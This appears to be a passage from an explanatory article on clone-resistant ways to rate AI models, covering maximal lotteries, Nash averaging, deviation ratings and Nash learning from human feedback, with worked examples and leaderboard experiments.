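In the table, A never loses, and any lottery that sometimes chooses B or C loses to A on average. The maximal lottery therefore gives A all the weight, as it does for any Condorcet winner. Each copy of C adds a column in which A wins 10 and a row that loses to A. A therefore keeps all the weight however many copies of C are added, whereas one added copy puts B first in a Bradley-Terry fit.

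Without a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery has to split the weight among several candidates. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. The maximal lottery gives each a third of the weight. The next table shows what happens when C has a copy, with self-comparisons counted as ties.

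| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 38% | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| Weight in the lottery | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

B has the highest average win rate because it now has two opponents that it nearly always beats. In the lottery, A and B still get a third each. C and its copy could divide their third in any proportion without affecting A or B.

Most cycles are less symmetrical. When three candidates form a cycle, each one's weight in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the cycle that Procaccia and colleagues used in their proof, the margins are 28 points for A over B, 28 for B over C and 10 for C over A, so A and C get about 42% each and B gets 15%. Adding the copy of C, which put B first on average win rate, leaves B's weight at 15%.

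### Why use a lottery?

Ranked pairs and Schulze are independent of clones too, and they normally choose a single winner. Maximal lotteries also have *population consistency*, meaning that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild conditions, only rules that use probabilities can have both independence of clones and population consistency.

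They also prove that maximal lotteries are the only method that combines population consistency with composition consistency, the stricter property that determines how clones divide their weight. If 60% of judges prefer C to its near-duplicate in the rock-paper-scissors example, C gets all of the pair's one-third share. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) first proved this result in a model that describes voters only as fractions of a population. It presents maximal lotteries as one way to settle the 18th-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because they are consistent across groups, like Borda's rule, and still elect the Condorcet winner.

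Randomness suits a chatbot, which usually samples its answers anyway, but it is less useful for a leaderboard, which has to rank even the candidates that get no weight.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues turned the weights into scores with a method called *Nash averaging*. They replace each margin with the log-odds of winning and solve the same kind of game. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If there are several equilibria, they use the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible and so divides it equally between copies. A candidate's score is its average log-odds against opponents drawn with those weights:

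score of y = Σ p(z) × ln(P(y, z)/P(z, y))

If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and the win rates are accurate, Nash averaging gives all the weight to the strongest candidate, and each candidate's score equals its true gap from the strongest. It therefore gives the same answer as a Bradley-Terry fit.

The answers differ when the model is misspecified. In the A, B, C example, A gets all the weight, so the scores depend only on results against A. On the chess-like scale, A has 0 points, C has −35 and B has −70. C's 35-point lead over B predicts that C beats B 55% of the time, but C wins only 30%. Adding copies of C can't change these scores, but the scores no longer predict who wins a particular matchup.

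Nash averaging can also score models against tasks instead of against each other. One player picks a model to get a high score, and the other picks a task to get a low one. Copying a model or a task then doesn't change the result. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first with the best programs because the equilibrium gave more weight to games that were hard for the programs. The researchers concluded that the programs had seemed better than humans because the collection of games favored the programs.

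Lanctot and colleagues call this *adversarial task selection* and report that it can produce counterintuitive rankings. The task player has an incentive to choose a task that every model fails, even if that task doesn't show which model is better.

### Treating prompts as a third player

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rewarding tasks merely for being hard. It uses a game with three players. Two of them each choose a model and try to beat each other. The third chooses a prompt or task and gains more when the two models' scores are further apart, so it gains nothing from a task that all models fail.

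Nash averaging doesn't extend easily to this game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and a computer can find one efficiently. With three players, there can be many unrelated equilibria with different payoffs, and the rules of the game don't determine which one to use for scoring. Similarly, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. Finding even one equilibrium in a three-player game can also be very hard.

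Copies can change which equilibrium has maximum entropy, so choosing that equilibrium doesn't solve the problem. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves 11 times out of 12. If "go straight" is listed twice, the maximum-entropy equilibrium becomes one in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight.

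Marris and colleagues use a broader kind of equilibrium. Imagine a coordinator who draws a combination of two models and a prompt at random and tells each player what to choose. The distribution of combinations is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player would gain on average by ignoring the coordinator and always making the same choice. For each option, which is a model or a prompt, the *deviation gain* is

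average payoff from always choosing the option − average payoff from following the coordinator

At equilibrium, every deviation gain is zero or negative. The method uses these gains as ratings and calculates them as follows.

1. Consider every possible distribution of combinations, and find one that makes the largest deviation gain among the unrated options as small as possible.
2. Give that gain as a rating to the options that prevent it from going any lower.
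3. Keep those ratings fixed and repeat the process for the other options until every option has a rating.

Each round is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Every round rates at least one option, so there can't be more rounds than options. The result is unique even when many distributions achieve it. An option rated 0 is as good for the player as following the coordinator, while one rated −0.2 gives the player 0.2 less on average.

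The proof that copies don't matter compares the linear programs before and after adding a copy. The copy adds a requirement identical to the original option's, which rules out nothing new. It also adds new combinations, but any probability the coordinator gives to the copy could go to the original without changing any deviation gain. The achievable gains are therefore the same as before, and so is the smallest possible maximum gain. Minimizing the sum of the gains would not work, because the sum would count the copied option twice.

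Marris and colleagues tested the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task. Average scores and Elo produced almost identical ratings. Deviation ratings tied four models for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each had its own strength, such as generating code for Claude and summarizing for Gemini. Choosing among the four therefore requires deciding which tasks matter. In an average, the weight of each kind of task depends on how many tasks of that kind are included.

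The researchers couldn't use Arena's votes because their game requires every model's result on every task, and each Arena prompt has answers from only two models.

### Redundant prompts

Liu and colleagues tested a similar three-player game on 17 models and Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for eight judgments of every pair of models on every prompt, 544,000 in all. To choose an equilibrium, they replaced ordinary entropy with a measure that counts identical options as one.

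Before they added any prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 extra prompts, Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in both equilibrium rankings even with 500.

The experiment shows how much someone could lower a model's Elo rating by repeatedly submitting prompts it handles badly. It doesn't show that Gemini deserved first place, because Gemini was also the judge and may have preferred its own answers.

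Redundant prompts can also influence what developers build. Liu and colleagues simulated models with several separate skills, and prompts that tested those skills in different proportions. In each round, a developer tried random improvements until a new model ranked first, and that model joined the leaderboard. Under Elo, successive models specialized in the skill that the original prompts tested most.

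If 50% of prompts test coding and 10% test translation, a given improvement in coding raises the average score five times as much as the same improvement in translation. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made the specialization worse, because the models differed most in the skill that developers had been improving, so the new prompts tested that skill too.

When developers optimized equilibrium ratings instead, the models' skills stayed more balanced across 32 simulations. If all the leading models are good at coding, coding prompts no longer separate them and get less weight, so developers have to improve other skills to raise their ratings. The simulation assumes that every skill is equally easy to improve. It also treats specialization as a problem, but if half of real requests are about coding, a developer has good reason to concentrate on it.

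### Nash learning from human feedback

The same game can guide training. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, the two players choose whole models instead of individual answers. Halpern and colleagues define the goal as the model with the best worst-case chance of writing the preferred answer:

choose π to maximize the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

For one prompt with a limited number of possible answers and no other constraints, the result is a maximal lottery over the answers. A language model can write far too many answers to list, so training approximates this equilibrium through *self-play*, in which the model learns to beat answers from its own earlier versions. Training doesn't use a reward model that scores every answer on a single scale.

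Nash learning limits distortion, the worst-case loss of value to the average user. When each annotator makes one comparison, no other method has a substantially better guarantee. As annotators become more reliable at picking the answer they value more, the distortion of standard reward learning becomes at least about twice that of Nash learning, even without a penalty for changing the model.

In practice, developers do penalize the model for moving away from its starting version. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in that case, but the comparison is with the best model that stays equally close to the starting version. At equilibrium, the probability of an answer is proportional to

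starting probability × e^(chance of beating the trained model's answers / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives answer C half the time and A and B a quarter each. With τ = 0.1, the trained model gives A 44% of the time, B 31% and C 25%. The reward model in the second section, fitted to comparisons among the starting model's answers, made B the most common answer.

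With the penalty, the trained model again depends partly on how often the starting model gives each answer. If the penalty is strong enough to keep C above 40%, the trained model still slightly favors B over A. So even when exact copies are guaranteed not to matter in an unrestricted game, the starting model's answer frequencies can still affect the trained model.

### Near-duplicates and near-ties

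Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-duplicate can change a maximal lottery no matter how similar it is to the original. Suppose A is a Condorcet winner with all the weight, and someone adds a paraphrase that 50.1% of judges prefer to A. If the paraphrase also beats every other answer, all the weight moves from A to the paraphrase. The two answers' Nash averages would be much steadier, with A less than 1 point behind the paraphrase. The weighted likelihood described earlier is designed for near-duplicates.

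Liu and colleagues also tested near-duplicate prompts by adding small random changes to the results on each copied prompt. Their equilibrium rankings changed gradually, even with 1,000 extra prompts, while Elo became as distorted as it had with exact copies. But the random changes were at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and real paraphrases of a prompt could change the results much more.

A bigger problem can arise when two leaders are nearly tied, because, as Balduzzi and colleagues show, a slight change in win rates can make the equilibrium jump. In a version of their example, X beats Y 82% of the time, Y beats Z 82% of the time, and X and Z are almost evenly matched. If Z beats X 50.5% of the time, the three form a cycle and all have a Nash average of zero. If X beats Z 50.5% of the time instead, X is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium puts all its weight on X. Y then falls about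 260 points behind X, while Z is less than 4 points behind, although Y still beats Z 82% of the time.

Y's score therefore depends on a contest it isn't part of. Distinguishing 50.5% from an even split takes about 38,000 votes between X and Z. The same change would shift X's average win rate by only a third of a percentage point.

Chance also limits the protection against copies on a live leaderboard. Identical models get different measured win rates, so the method treats them as near-duplicates rather than exact copies. One lucky copy of a leading model could then appear to beat every rival and receive all the weight.

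### Relying on a few opponents

When one model beats all the others, Nash averaging in effect uses that model as the anchor. In the study of 22 anchors described earlier, it would put all the weight on OpenAI's o3, which was the strongest model but the worst anchor. The ranking of the other models could therefore be less reliable.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, influence on the ratings was also concentrated in a few prompts that separated the strongest models. This may suit a company choosing between the two best models, but it provides less evidence about weaker models and makes judging errors on those few prompts matter more.

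The ratings also depend on which equilibrium is used. Liu and colleagues found 128 equilibria of one type in their game, each giving the models different ratings. They chose one that was relatively safe for players who weren't sure which equilibrium the others would follow. Three models tied for first under their alternative method, which used coarse correlated equilibria, while the Nash version separated them. Operators no longer have to choose which duplicates to remove, but they have to choose the game and the equilibrium.

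Complete data for a three-player game also quickly becomes difficult to collect. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware. But a leaderboard with 427 models and just 500 prompts would have more than 91 million combinations of two models and a prompt.

### Should frequent prompts count more?

A scoring method that ignores copied prompts also ignores how often people ask them. If 80% of a company's customers want help with spreadsheets and 1% want poems, the company probably cares most about spreadsheets. But a three-player method might give poems more weight because the leading models differ more on them.

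Marris and colleagues argue that Arena's visitors may not represent everyone who uses language models, and that anyone can submit the same kind of prompt repeatedly. Both are good reasons not to trust raw frequencies. An operator with reliable data on what its users ask can do better by weighting the prompts to match.

If each prompt acts as a voter, a maximal lottery can be unaffected by copied models and still depend on how often each prompt appears. The table shows which kinds of copy can affect each method's result when the data are accurate.

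| Method | Copied models | Copied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Maximal lottery, with prompts as voters | No effect on other models | Can change the result |
| Nash averaging, models against models | No effect | Can change the result |
| Nash averaging, models against tasks | No effect | No effect |
| Deviation ratings, with prompts as a player | No effect | No effect |

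For a public leaderboard, the methods in the second and third rows are easier to defend when the prompts come from a representative sample of users. The method in the last row is more suitable when nobody knows where the prompts came from, or when someone has an incentive to flood the site with them.

### How well do the methods work with limited data?

These guarantees depend on accurate win rates, which take many comparisons to estimate. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly different methods find the right ranking. They simulated eight agents and 50 tasks. In each round, a method received one noisy score for each of two agents on one task and then ranked all eight. They repeated the test using published results from 57 Atari games.

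The table shows the average percentage of pairs in the wrong order over 10,000 rounds. The ranking of agents was mostly consistent across the simulated tasks. Soft Condorcet Optimization is a newer method that adjusts scores so that they disagree with fewer of the recorded comparisons.

| Method | Simulated tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
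| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after each round instead of solving the game again with all the data. Elo did well on both datasets, despite its theoretical weaknesses. Maximal lotteries made about twice as many errors as Elo, and Nash averaging made roughly ten times as many.

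The researchers attribute Nash averaging's poor results to adversarial task selection. This version compared agents with tasks, so its equilibrium can favor tasks whose rankings differ greatly from the overall ranking. On 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents were in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

The test also favored methods that treat tasks equally. In the simulation, every task's ranking was a random variation on one true ranking. For Atari, the researchers defined the correct ranking as the one that disagreed least, on average, with the rankings from all 57 games. By that standard, a method that deliberately gives some games more weight is wrong whenever the extra weight changes the order. The researchers added no copies of agents or tasks, so they measured how much accuracy the equilibrium methods lose on ordinary data but didn't test the methods'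 protection against copies. They also didn't include language models or compare deviation ratings with the other methods.
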